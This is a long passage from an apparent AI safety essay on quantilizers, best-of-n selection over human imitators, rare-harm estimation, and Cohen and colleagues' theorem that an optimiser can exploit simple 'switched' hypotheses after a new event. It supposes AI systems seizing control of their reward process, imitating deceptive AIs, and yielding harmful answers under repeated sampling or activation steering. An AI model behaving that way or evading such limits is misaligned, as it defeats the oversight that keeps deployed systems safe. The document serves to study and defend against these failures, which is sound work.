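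Errors in the preliminary imitator can misplace the cut-off, so that the method keeps too many or too few recorded actions, but they can't introduce an action that nobody took. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give this as the method's main safety benefit in domains where the recorded behaviour is known to be safe.

They also prove a lower bound on how much the method improves on the recorded behaviour. One term in the bound is the imitation error from training on the remaining (1 − τ)N examples, divided by 1 − τ. This division is unnecessary, since filtering before training should avoid multiplying the error in this way. It remains because, at one step, the proof replaces the overall share of examples that pass the filter with its upper limit of 1. Under the paper's assumptions that share is exactly 1 − τ, and using this value cancels the division.

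Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that filtered imitation scored higher than plain imitation on all 12 data sets from simulated running and hopping robots, with 62.8 against 49.9 on one of them. They tried four values of τ and reported the best for each data set. In a smaller synthetic problem, strict filters gave better results on average when data was plentiful but more erratic results when it was scarce. None of these experiments measured a rare harm.

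The main practical objection to filtering demonstrations before training is that it leaves little data. Carey also trained quantilizers by ranking human demonstrations and copying the best. His strictest setting kept the top 1%, which for video pinball meant about four of the 380 recorded games. The developer must also train a new imitator whenever the score or the cut-off changes. On the other hand, a small set of demonstrations is easy to inspect. The top 1% of 6,000 demonstrations is 60, and an expert could read them all before training begins.

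### Measuring the harm rate

A developer who can't prove that the imitator's harm rate is low can try to measure it. If the true rate were one in ten thousand, N samples would all be harmless with probability 0.9999^N, which falls to 5% at N = 29,956. The developer therefore needs about 30,000 samples, all harmless, to support a rate below one in ten thousand with 95% confidence.

For best-of-100, this supports a limit of only 1%. To support a limit of one in ten thousand after selection, the developer could collect three million clean samples from the imitator. Alternatively, the developer could run best-of-100 itself 30,000 times and examine the winners, which also takes three million samples but requires judging only 30,000 of them. This second test is usually better because it reflects how the score ranks harmful outputs, but the developer has to repeat it whenever the score or n changes.

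Neither test requires the human harm rate, which is hard to measure precisely. Even if all of WebGPT's 6,000 demonstrations were clean, they would support only the conclusion that the human rate is below one in 2,000. So a measured harm rate for the imitator can replace the claim that it closely resembles people, at least for the harms and situations the test covers.

The test depends on a reliable judge. If the harm rate is one in ten thousand and the judge wrongly flags one safe output in a thousand, there will be about ten false alarms for every real case. Missed harms are more dangerous than false alarms. If the judge never recognises a plan that closes the reserve power stations as harmful, a larger sample won't reveal the problem.

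#### Estimating rare harms with fewer samples

Importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed by drawing them from an altered model that produces harmful outputs more often. The developer then corrects for this by weighting each harmful output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular disastrous plan, each occurrence of that plan counts as one thousandth of an occurrence.

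In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made the altered model by adding a vector to the original's internal activations, so that it was less likely to refuse harmful requests. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a harm rate near one in ten thousand.

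They also showed that checking one answer per request can miss harmful answers that appear when a model is sampled many times. They gave 313 harmful requests to five models that developers had trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random samples for each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Choosing the highest-scoring sample would also pick out these harmful answers if the score favoured them.

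For still rarer events, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) trains the altered model instead of steering it. The method adjusts a copy of the original model's weights to make the event more common, with a penalty that keeps the copy close to the original. Plain sampling would need about 10¹¹ outputs to estimate a probability of one in a billion to within 10%. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included.

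Yang and colleagues needed to know the true probabilities, so they tested simple events, such as the appearance of a particular token. The models were small, with at most 2.6 billion parameters. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, the 95th-percentile error for the rarest events averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. That is larger than the tenfold difference between the ratio caps of best-of-10 and best-of-100.

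Importance sampling can also fail without warning. If there are two ways to cause a blackout and the altered model almost always produces the first, the estimate will usually leave out the second, and the weights will still look stable because the missing cases aren't in the sample. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that an underestimate can miss a real failure, while an overestimate causes false alarms or misdirects auditing effort. When the estimate is made before selection, an underestimate is much worse, because selection can then multiply the uncounted harm by up to the ratio cap.

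Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model rather than an altered one. They generate many answers in parallel and pause at intervals to sort the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to end in harm. They copy some of the answers that seem more likely to do so and drop some of the others, adjusting the weights so that each group keeps its total probability. The final estimate is correct on average however they sort the answers, though poor sorting makes it noisier. The developer can also reuse the samples when the definition of harm changes. This would help after an unexpected incident, when the developer wants to know how often the imitator does something that no earlier test covered.

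#### From one question to many

Each of these estimates applies to a single prompt, and small changes in wording can change the estimate greatly. Angell and colleagues used another language model to reword each request in 25 ways, without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the model Phi-4 had an estimated harm rate of about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. Best-of-100 could raise the rate to at most about 0.01% with the original wording, but with the worst rewording the calculated limit would exceed 100% and so be of no use.

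Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to use a small test set to predict the worst cases among many prompts. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). They assume that the upper tail of these scores has the Gumbel form, one of three that extreme-value theory allows, so the highest score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

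Tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer among 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, and 72% of the time across all the test sizes tried. About a third of the forecasts were too low. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little compute but misses other wordings of the same information.

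A developer who plans to use best-of-n should make such forecasts from selected outputs, because selection can raise each prompt's probability by up to a factor of n and may change which prompts are worst. The forecasts also depend heavily on which prompts are in the test set. They assume that later prompts come from the same distribution, so they give no assurance about new kinds of situation, where an imitator has the least evidence of what people would do.

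## Why a careful imitator leaves room for inhuman behaviour in new situations

When a situation is unlike anything in its training data, an imitator has to guess what people would do. A better learning method does not necessarily make the remaining errors harmless. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues study an idealised imitator that weighs every possible explanation of its training data. They prove that even this imitator gives some probability to behaviour no person would show, and that an optimiser can exploit this.

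### Bayesian imitation and description length

A Bayesian imitator starts with a list of hypotheses, each a complete rule for how likely the demonstrators are to take any action. Each hypothesis has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. After each recorded action, the imitator multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis assigned to that action, then rescales the weights. Its prediction is the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions.

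Suppose there are two hypotheses about how grid operators respond to an alarm. The first, with a starting weight of 0.8, is that they call the control room half the time. The second, with a starting weight of 0.2, is that they always call. If the operators call after each of five alarms, the weights become 0.11 and 0.89, and the imitator calls at the next alarm with probability 0.94.

The starting weights matter most in situations the record doesn't cover. Cohen and colleagues set each hypothesis's weight by its description length, the number of bits in the shortest computer program that implements it. A hypothesis whose program is ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. One extra bit halves the weight, and ten extra bits divide it by about a thousand. This is a precise form of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations.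 Ray Solomonoff developed the method in the 1960s and applied it to every computable hypothesis.

Solomonoff's method learns very well on average. If a program of B bits describes the demonstrators exactly, the imitator gives every sequence of actions at least 2^(−B) times its human probability, so KL(H‖M) is at most 0.69 × B nats over the whole record, however long it is. For a million-bit description and a billion recorded actions, that averages less than 0.001 nats per action. This guarantee keeps the imitator from giving far too little probability to what people do, but it does little to limit the probability the imitator gives to actions people would not take.

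### Close to the imitator, far from the people

KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, the rule that if two towns are each within 10 km of a third, they are within 20 km of each other. Cohen and colleagues prove this with the coin whose owner always chooses tails. Even if the imitator chooses heads only 0.5% of the time, which puts the owner 0.005 nats from it, a policy that copies the imitator is infinitely far from the owner.

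The coin example shows that such a gap is possible, but it doesn't establish what probability a good imitator would put on heads. Theorem 1 in the same paper gives a figure.

### The theorem and its proof

Take a goal U, such as a large total forecast saving, and an event E that has just happened for the first time, such as national demand passing 60 gigawatts. Let v be any target below the best expected score that a policy could achieve from here, according to the Bayesian model's own predictions of the world. Then some policy π scores above v and satisfies

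KL(π‖M) ≤ 0.69 × D nats

D is a number of bits, the sum of four description lengths: that of the goal, that of the event, that of the number the search below needs as its target, and a constant for the rest of the program. (The theorem as printed divides by log 2 where the proof allows multiplication, which makes the limit about twice as loose if the logarithms are natural.)

The proof builds a switched copy of every hypothesis about the operators. Each copy behaves exactly like the original until demand passes 60 gigawatts, then searches for a policy that scores above v and follows it. The extra instructions take at most D bits, so each copy starts with at least 2^(−D) times the weight of its original.

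Data from before the event cannot change that ratio, because a hypothesis and its switched copy make identical predictions until then. So when demand passes 60 gigawatts, the switched copies together hold at least 2^(−D) of the total weight. They now all follow the same policy π, so the imitator M gives any course of action at least 2^(−D) times its probability under π, however the world responds. The ratio π/M therefore never exceeds 2^D, and the KL divergence, which is an average of the logarithm of that ratio, is at most D × ln 2.

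The third description length can be kept small. The search needs the product of v and the probability of the entire history, which could have endless digits, but v can be any value below the best, so it can be rounded to make the product simple. Coming within 1% of the best score takes about eight bits. Recording the size of the history's probability takes about 50 more, even if that probability is as small as 2 to the power of minus a trillion.

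Cohen and colleagues assume that a policy scoring close to the maximum would often be harmful, since the score is imperfect and a capable agent might get the highest reward by taking control of the process that issues it. The KL limit applies to the agent's total divergence over its lifetime, so the agent can copy the imitator for years without using any of the limit, wait for a simple new event, and then use all of it at once.

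Other limits on distance from the imitator have the same problem. A ratio cap fails once it reaches 2^D. Cohen and colleagues also prove that a limit on total variation is worse. An agent allowed to move 1% of the probability will move all of it to the actions with the highest expected score, since moving it elsewhere would use as much of the limit and gain less. It will do this even if the imitator is perfect and people never take those actions.

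### Why more data helps so little

The length of the training record enters the theorem only through the rounded number, where its effect is logarithmic. If the record comes to include people's responses to demand above 60 gigawatts, the imitator will discard the copies that switch at that event, but other copies switch at the next new event.

As the record gets longer, fewer simple events are left to happen for the first time. Many of the new events in a child's second month are easy to describe, whereas new events in an adult's life take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the description length of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including log t, log log t and any further repetition of the logarithm.

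Their proof relies on the step count, because "step T has arrived" is always a new event and some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. The next such number may lie far beyond the life of any machine, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. A more practical version uses only powers of two, since the next one always arrives by the time the record doubles in length. Under a standard method of encoding numbers, going from a million steps to a trillion adds between one and two bits to the description of the next power of two. A million times more data would therefore reduce the weight of the switched copies by a factor of about three.

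Nobody expects grid operators to behave strangely at step 1,048,576, and a sensible imitator might ignore the clock. But more ordinary new events are common. Cohen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, whose developers have enormous data sets and still encounter unprecedented road conditions all the time.

### What this implies for selection

The theorem concerns reinforcement learning agents with a limit on KL divergence, and extending it to best-of-n takes a short inference. Drawing a whole course of action from a Bayesian imitator is the same as picking one hypothesis at random according to its weight and following it to the end. After the new event, each draw therefore follows the switched policy with probability at least 2^(−D), and about 2^D draws have a 63% chance of including it. If that draw also scores highest, best-of-n returns it.

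| D (bits) | Weight of the switched copies | KL limit (nats) | Draws for a 63% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 1 in a million | 13.9 | 1 million |
| 30 | 1 in a billion | 20.8 | 1 billion |
| 100 | 1 in 10³⁰ | 69 | 10³⁰ |

Nobody could draw enough samples to apply a hundred bits of selection, but the same quantity, about 69 nats, is a modest KL limit for an agent's whole lifetime. An agent permitted 0.1 nats per token would reach it in about 700 tokens. The theorem is therefore a stronger objection to KL limits than to drawing a few hundred samples.

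Selecting at every step can take far fewer samples. Suppose D is 40 and that, after the event, the switched copies always take the highest-scoring action, which people take a quarter of the time. Best-of-16 finds this action 99% of the time at each decision, so it has an 82% chance of finding it at all of 20 decisions. If the imitator treats the selected actions as evidence about people, each one multiplies the odds of the switched copies by four. Since 4²⁰ equals 2⁴⁰, 20 such actions make the odds even, using 16 samples per decision, or 320 in total. The imitator's next action then has about a 50% chance of coming from the switched policy, even without further selection and although people often take each of the earlier actions.

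Without selection, a weight of one in a billion matters little. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter dismiss the idea that an imitator would act as people do in most contexts and optimally in a few special ones, calling this a "curiously cumbersome" model of the data. The switched copies are cumbersome in this way, which is why their weight is small. The two papers are compatible because Cohen and Hutter's is about what an imitator usually does, while the other is about what an optimiser can find in it.

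### How much of this applies to real systems

A neural network does not keep a list of every computable hypothesis, which Cohen and colleagues call the main limitation of their negative result. They defend assuming such a list as an idealisation of extremely careful, open-minded reasoning, and argue that if such reasoning fails, developers whose systems are becoming more careful and open-minded should worry. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites several studies that find large networks are biased towards simplicity.

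That bias is weaker than the proof requires. The imitator must reserve some probability for every switched copy, including those whose trigger has never appeared in the data. Training fits a single set of parameters to the data, and it need not reserve any probability for behaviour that has not affected the training loss. Experiments are needed to find out how a network spreads its small probabilities over inhuman behaviours. Cohen and colleagues' test on the language model Mixtral supports the claim that simple behaviours are easy to bring out, but not the claim that near-optimal behaviours are simple.

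The theorem also proves only that a high-scoring policy exists close to the imitator in KL divergence. A perfect optimiser with a large enough KL allowance would match that policy's score by definition, but best-of-n must first draw the policy and then give it the highest score among the samples. For a full search procedure, D probably exceeds 100 bits, since the rounded number alone can take about 60 bits.

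The proof doesn't require the switched copies to optimise anything, so the same argument works for simpler behaviours such as "after the event, do nothing" or "after the event, repeat the last action". These might take only 10 or 20 bits to describe, beyond the description of the event. A selector is therefore much more likely to find a crude behaviour that happens to score well than a brilliant plan to seize control. For the grid, even a crude behaviour such as refusing every request to start a reserve station might do serious harm.

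### An imitator that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* proposes to fix this with a pessimistic imitator, which takes each action with the lowest probability that any of its plausible hypotheses gives it, and asks for help the rest of the time. Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation specifies four features, such as a Michelin star, and the agent asks for each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. That gives 531,441 hypotheses about the agent. At one point in a run, the plausible hypotheses put the probability of one recommendation between 0.11 and 0.44, so the imitator used 0.11.

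The switched copies lose their influence under this rule. Suppose one of them gives a high probability to closing every reserve station, and the true hypothesis gives that action a probability of zero. If both are plausible, the minimum is zero and the imitator asks for help. If the copy's weight is too small for it to count as plausible, the imitator ignores it. The imitator also learns only from actions that people took, so its own selected actions can't lead it to conclude that people have changed.

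As long as the true hypothesis remains plausible, the imitator never gives an action more than its human probability, so the n-fold bound on harm holds when selecting from its samples. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues deduce that any policy within a given KL divergence of the pessimistic imitator is at least as close to the people being imitated. They summarise the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

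Asking for help also adds some risk. If the imitator asks with probability θ, a person then chooses from the full range of human actions, in addition to those the imitator already allows. An action can therefore occur up to 1 + θ times as often as it would if a person had acted throughout, and these factors multiply over many steps. Cohen and colleagues prove that events that are very unlikely when the demonstrator acts stay unlikely when the imitator acts with help. But their upper limit on the probability of such events falls only with roughly the cube of the logarithm of the human probability, so it is much weaker than a limit proportional to that probability.

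### What asking costs

Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked the travel agent for help only 487 times on average, or for about 4% of the recommendations, and no client left. The theoretical guarantee is far weaker. For this example, the proved limit on the sum of the cubed request probabilities is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, and Cohen and colleagues say they don't know whether better limits exist.

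In the discussion under michaelcohen's forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), alignment researcher Paul Christiano explained why no general guarantee can be very good. Suppose there are N equally likely hypotheses, one of them correct, and N dangerous decisions. At one decision, unknown in advance, all the wrong hypotheses make the same catastrophic prediction. At each of the others, all but one of the wrong hypotheses agree with the correct one, and the remaining one predicts that the correct action would be catastrophic. Every decision looks the same to the imitator, with one hypothesis against all the rest, so it has to ask every time. The number of requests therefore grows as one over the starting weight of the correct hypothesis, which is astronomically small for a realistic model of a human.

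Cohen accepted the example but thought it unrealistic. Most wrong hypotheses fail on ordinary data, so a period of plain observation would quickly rule them out. After that, the important quantity is the weight left on hypotheses that predict well until a chosen moment, relative to the weight on the truth.

Vanessa Kosoy sketched a rule in the same discussion that depends on this ratio. Suppose malign hypotheses have a total weight of at most ε, and the true one has at least δ. With two possible actions and no randomness, the imitator takes an action if its weight exceeds the other's by more than ε, or if no surviving hypothesis supports the other. Otherwise it asks. Early requests each remove about half the surviving weight, and later ones each remove at least one hypothesis, so the total number of requests is roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ. If ε is one in ten million and δ is one in a billion,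 that is about 120 requests, compared with a billion in the worst case Christiano described. Christiano agreed that this settled the simple case, but in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* he gave a significant probability to ε/δ being 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would make the rule useless.

Later work confirms that how often an agent must ask for help depends on whether its mentor's behaviour can be learned. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in general an algorithm must either ask a mentor constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that is learnable when mistakes are harmless, however, the rate of asking can fall to zero while the agent does almost as well as the mentor. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses a rule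 of this kind, in which the agent acts alone in situations close to ones it has already asked about and asks in all others. The rule needs a good measure of closeness, because by most measures a routine maintenance request looks the same whether three reserve stations are running or none.

The larger obstacle is computation, since no one knows how to run a faithful version of the pessimistic imitator at the scale of a modern language model. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) gives a procedure that can be run, using k separate models. In each round, it picks one of the models at random and samples an output from it. In the strictest version, it accepts the output with probability equal to the lowest probability that any of the k models assigns to that output, divided by the average of all k probabilities. If it accepts nothing in R rounds, it declines to answer.

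Multiplying the probabilities of the two steps shows that each round returns a given output with probability equal to the lowest that any of the k models assigns it. Over R rounds, the output's probability is at most R times that, which is the n-fold bound with the safest model in place of the people. A looser version uses the average of the s lowest probabilities and is safe if at least s of the models are. The guarantee therefore requires some of the models to be safe, but we don't need to know which. Models trained on the same record may all have the same gap in a new situation, so their agreement is weaker evidence of safety there than in familiar situations.

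An imitator limited in this way also gives up some ability. Cohen and colleagues say their method offers a way to get decent superhuman performance without catastrophe, but that they have no way to get the very best performance. In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter objected that the plan works only until somebody wants an AI to do what people can't. Another argued that people can judge unfamiliar results better than unfamiliar methods. They would reasonably reward a cure for malaria even if they would never have taken some of the steps towards it. Ruling out such steps is a real drawback, but the freedom to take them also lets an optimiser exploit an imperfect score.

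Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) use the argument about new events to build a safeguard for an agent that maximises reward. The agent's true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its model allows for a reward as low as −L. For any simple event that has not yet happened, some hypotheses predict a reward of −L from that event onwards, and no past data can rule them out. If these hypotheses have one millionth of the total weight and L is two million, the agent's expected reward falls to about −1, the level at which it must hand control to a trusted mentor. They prove that if L is at least 2 to the power of the event's description length plus a constant, the optimising part of the agent never causes that event before a mentor does.

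The agent asks less and less often, and it eventually does about as well as its best mentor at almost all steps. But each extra bit of protection doubles L, and the proven limit on the number of safety handovers grows in proportion to L. The agent also cannot be computed exactly, avoids beneficial novelties along with harmful ones, and might build a successor that lacks the safeguard.

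## Arguments about whether human behaviour is a suitable base distribution

Limiting a selection rule to at most 100 times the base distribution's expected harm ensures safety only if that harm is low enough to begin with. The case for quantilizers usually assumes that the base distribution is human behaviour. Critics have questioned whether a model of human behaviour produces many outputs worth selecting, and whether all of its outputs are ones a human would produce.

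### When the predictor is nearly certain

In an online discussion of Taylor's proposal, one commenter asked where the variety in the base distribution would come from. A very good model might predict with near certainty that a person will write one particular plan. A worse model would spread its probability over more plans, but that spread would come from the model's mistakes rather than from the person.

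Suppose a model gives X a probability of 99.9% and every alternative scores higher than X. Best-of-100 and a 1% quantilizer both still return X about 90% of the time, so selection changes little. But if the person would always write X, the other 0.1% is model error, and selection raises the error rate from 0.1% to about 10%.

The reply was that a person could have made many other plans, and often the only reason they didn't was what happened to come to mind. A developer could therefore vary the person's starting conditions, for example by having the model predict the choice with the options listed in a different order, with the room slightly warmer, or just after the person had thought of some random words. Even if each prediction were nearly certain, the collection would still contain some variety.

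The cost bound would then be relative to the average over all the starting conditions, including any that lead to bad decisions. The commenter who proposed the idea gave the example of deciding whether to wear a jacket, where changing the temperature makes the decision worse. Selection adds to this problem because it favours conditions that lead to high scores. If the developer varies how much electricity a grid manager expects people to use next winter, the plans that save the most will come from the versions of the manager who expect the least demand and so close the most reserve stations. Changing the order of a list is safer but may not change the plan much.

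Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tried something similar while using OpenAI's GPT-4o to simulate answers to opinion surveys. Shuffling the answer options and rewording the questions from call to call reduced the gap between the simulated and real answers by 21%. Telling the model about the person looks less promising. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, gave models facts about individual participants in psychology experiments, such as their age, nationality and education, but this barely changed how well the models predicted each participant's responses.

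Models are still far from predicting human behaviour with near certainty. Binz and colleagues collected 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants and tested models on a held-out part of the data. The best model assigned the actual responses a geometric mean probability of about 21%. That figure doesn't separate people's unpredictability from the model's limitations. But even a far better model would lack information about what a person was thinking at the time, or which of several trusted people was at the keyboard, and a plan of several hundred words involves many small choices. Near certainty is therefore a more serious worry for yes-or-no decisions than for long outputs. Model errors are a worry for both, and varying the starting conditions doesn't remove them.

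Another commenter suggested leaving human behaviour out of the base distribution and giving more probability to actions with less impact on the world. This would avoid the need for a complicated model of humans, but the guarantee would then depend on the measure of impact.

### When the imitator can't solve a problem in the human way

Taylor used Sudoku to describe a different difficulty. Suppose a person and an AI can both solve the puzzles, but the AI can't use the person's method. An imitator trained on the person's solutions will then usually fail, even though the AI could solve the puzzle another way.

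For example, suppose people solve a puzzle with 50 empty cells 90% of the time, while the imitator fills each cell correctly with probability 80%, independently of the others, and so solves the whole puzzle about once in 70,000 attempts. A 1% quantilizer returns the solution at most 0.14% of the time. A rule that always returns it needs a ratio cap of about 70,000, which also allows harmful outputs to become 70,000 times as likely. Always solving the puzzle is only an 11% increase over how often people solve it, so nearly all of the factor of 70,000 comes from the imitator's weakness.

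If each cell could be scored separately, best-of-4 at each cell would solve the puzzle 92% of the time with only 200 draws, but the ratio cap would be 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰.

An optimiser limited by KL divergence could also return the solution every time, with a divergence of 11.2 nats from the imitator. Taylor worries that such an optimiser might not solve the puzzle in a human way, because a KL limit lets it make some outputs far more likely than the imitator does. This is harmless with Sudoku, since the solution is the same whoever finds it. But many plans for a power grid have the same forecast saving, and an imitator that can't follow the engineering behind a good plan may reach that saving more easily by closing reserve stations.

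Taylor suggested that the person and the AI might have to compromise on a method that both can carry out. This would restrict the system to tasks for which such a method exists. A more accurate imitator would also help. Unlike a larger ratio cap, it would make good solutions more likely without allowing more harm.

### Rare competence and non-human authors

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn doubts that quantilizing adds much to an imitator, partly because of the computation it requires. Halving q adds one bit of optimisation but doubles the number of samples, so q = 1% gives 6.6 bits from 100 samples, and q = one in a million gives 20 bits from a million samples. Jermyn expects that developers would gain more ability by training a bigger model for longer.

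The limit on harm also doubles with every bit of selection. If scores are normally distributed, reducing q from 1% to one in a million raises the average gain from 2.7 to 4.9 standard deviations, but multiplies both the number of samples and the worst-case harm by 10,000. This is a good argument against very small values of q but a much weaker one against moderate values, since 100 samples already provide more than half of the 4.9 gain. WebGPT's best-of-64 also did better than reinforcement learning against the same reward model. One commenter added that training a second model on the selected outputs might avoid the need for repeated sampling.

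Jermyn's other argument is about whom the model imitates. Jermyn imagines prompting it for a plan by a good and extremely capable person. Even a single sample could go wrong, because the model might write as someone who wrongly believes they are good, or as a biologist whose useful invention also makes engineered pandemics more likely. Jermyn regards the biologist case as a problem with making people more capable, which isn't unique to AI. With many samples, the selected plan may come from an imitation of a more capable biologist than any now alive, or of a deceptive AI pretending to be a human biologist.

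If one sample in 10,000 imitates such an AI and those samples always score highest, they make up 1% of a quantilizer's outputs at q = 1% and all of them at q = 0.01%.

The ratio cap at least limits how quickly this happens. Changing the prompt has no such limit, because it replaces the base distribution. If a prompt is for work that no person could do, a good predictor may assign the most probability to an AI author, and then even the first sample is probably not an imitation of a person. A developer who wants exceptional work can therefore track the risk better by selecting moderately among samples from an ordinary prompt than by drawing one sample from an extravagant one.

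A commenter replied that quantilizers were meant to be safer than systems that aren't built on an imitator, in cases where the training distribution is safe and the task needs only light filtering. They were never meant to make imitators safer. This is a fair defence of Taylor's proposal, but it doesn't help a developer who already has an imitator and is deciding whether to select from its samples. The commenter also expected the trade-off between filtering and safety to matter less than an unsafe training distribution. Which matters more depends on how much each raises the harm rate. In the grid example, the imitator's error and best-of-100 can each multiply that rate by 100.

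Another commenter objected that the guarantee holds only if the hidden cost of each action has an upper limit, and Jermyn agreed. But Taylor's proof needs a limit only on the average hidden cost of people's actions.

A third suggestion was to ask only for fairly good biology research, and to keep training the model on its own outputs so that the research it produces as "fairly good" gradually improves. Jermyn was not much reassured, since there could be a continuous path from an average human to a dangerous model. The ratio caps of successive rounds also multiply, so the overall cap loosens with each round.

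### Is a quantilizer just a maximiser with a short output?

One forum post claims that a quantilizer is effectively a perfect maximiser that must specify its strategy in fewer than log₂(1/q) bits, or about 6.6 bits for q = 1%. The post notes that MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its input and output and was not satisfied with the idea, and concludes that quantilizers fail too.

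The claim needs two proofs. The post's first proof, that the maximiser scores at least as well, uses a fixed pseudo-random list of strategies drawn from the base distribution. About one in every 1/q strategies is in the top fraction q, so the maximiser can find one early in the list and output only its position, which takes log₂(1/q) bits plus a small constant.

This works for any base distribution, including a human one, and the resulting maximiser is best-of-n. With exactly log₂(1/q) bits, it has a 63% chance of finding a strategy in the top fraction q. Two more bits raise that chance to 98%, but make its ratio cap four times the quantilizer's. A "small constant" number of bits can therefore matter a great deal for safety, since 30 extra bits would multiply the cap by a billion.

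The equivalence also doesn't make the quantilizer dangerous. A maximiser that uses seven bits to choose among 128 human plans can raise the harm rate by at most a factor of 128, however capable it is, but no such limit applies when it chooses among 128 unknown programs. The list of human plans must be freshly drawn each time, because a maximiser that reuses a list containing one disastrous plan may choose that plan every time.

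To show that the quantilizer scores at least as well as the maximiser, the post assumes that a strategy which takes n bits to specify has a base probability of about 2⁻ⁿ. This would be reasonable for random computer programs, but not for human behaviour. Suppose an instruction to close all five reserve stations takes 20 bits and has the highest score. A maximiser with 20 bits will always give it. If people close all five in only one of every 10 billion plans, a quantilizer over their plans with q = 2⁻²⁰ will give it at most about once in 10,000 times. The claimed equivalence therefore fails in this case, and the quantilizer is much safer.

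A commenter gave the example of a coffee-making robot. Random motor signals nearly always leave it twitching on the floor, so a quantilizer over them needs an extremely small q to be useful. If people control the robot with a joystick and succeed half the time, a quantilizer over their actions with q = 25% will outperform them. The commenter described this as equivalent to an imitator of humans whose random seed comes from a superintelligence that can output only two bits. This is a much more reasonable version of the equivalence and amounts to best-of-4.

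The bit-limit argument is wrong about people but partly right about the Bayesian imitator that Cohen and colleagues studied. After a new event, that imitator assigns every sufficiently simple policy a probability of at least 2⁻ᴰ, even if no person would follow it. If such a policy scores highest and q is no larger than 2⁻ᴰ, the quantilizer always returns it.

### How human are current language models?

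Most language models developers use in 2026 do not purely imitate people. Their training text includes writing by other AI systems, and developers then post-train them to act as assistants that follow instructions instead of just continuing text.

#### AI writing in the training text

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated that about 24% of the web pages open to crawlers contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They used more than five million pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected for AI detector errors. The share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. The share was 11.6% on the most central sites in the web's link network and 27.5% on the least central.

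These figures count pages with any AI-edited text, and training sets are not random samples of the latest web, since developers can use older pages and filter newer ones. But if an imitator reproduced this mixture and the AI-influenced pages all scored above the others, a quantilizer with q below 24% would never return purely human text.

Training only on older text avoids the problem. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces a corpus of Polish text from before 1918, describes several such models in other languages. One is TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens of English written before 1913. Its training data contains no AI-written text for it to imitate, but its samples also reflect a world without modern power grids. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that TypewriterLM's loss is 1.24 bits per byte on text from before its cut-off and 1.60 on later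 text, so it models more recent people noticeably less well.

A cut-off at the end of 2021 would be more practical, because Visokay and colleagues found little AI writing on the web before 2022. *Wieszcz-XIX* also describes ChronoGPT, a series of models with yearly versions from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text available by its date. The training data for such a model would still contain nothing about how people respond to later events.

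#### What post-training does to the spread of answers

Jang and colleagues asked models to choose at random with stated probabilities, such as picking A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. They measured the total variation distance between the distribution of the models' choices and the requested distribution, averaged over five tasks.

| Model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
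|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

For another model, OLMo-2, the error rose at every stage of post-training, from 0.24 to 0.44. Further training on text without instructions did not have this effect on Qwen2.5. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, the post-trained GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of calls.

This is the same problem as with the near-certain predictor, except that the certainty isn't based on what people do. In the survey experiment, Jang and colleagues described a person to GPT-4o and asked the same question 50 times. For 57% of the combinations of person and question, it gave the same answer every time, so best-of-50 would achieve nothing. The pretrained models were not very accurate either. If an imitator's total variation distance from people, e, were 0.20, the bound n × (H(A) + e) would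 be at least 1 from five samples onwards and so guarantee nothing.

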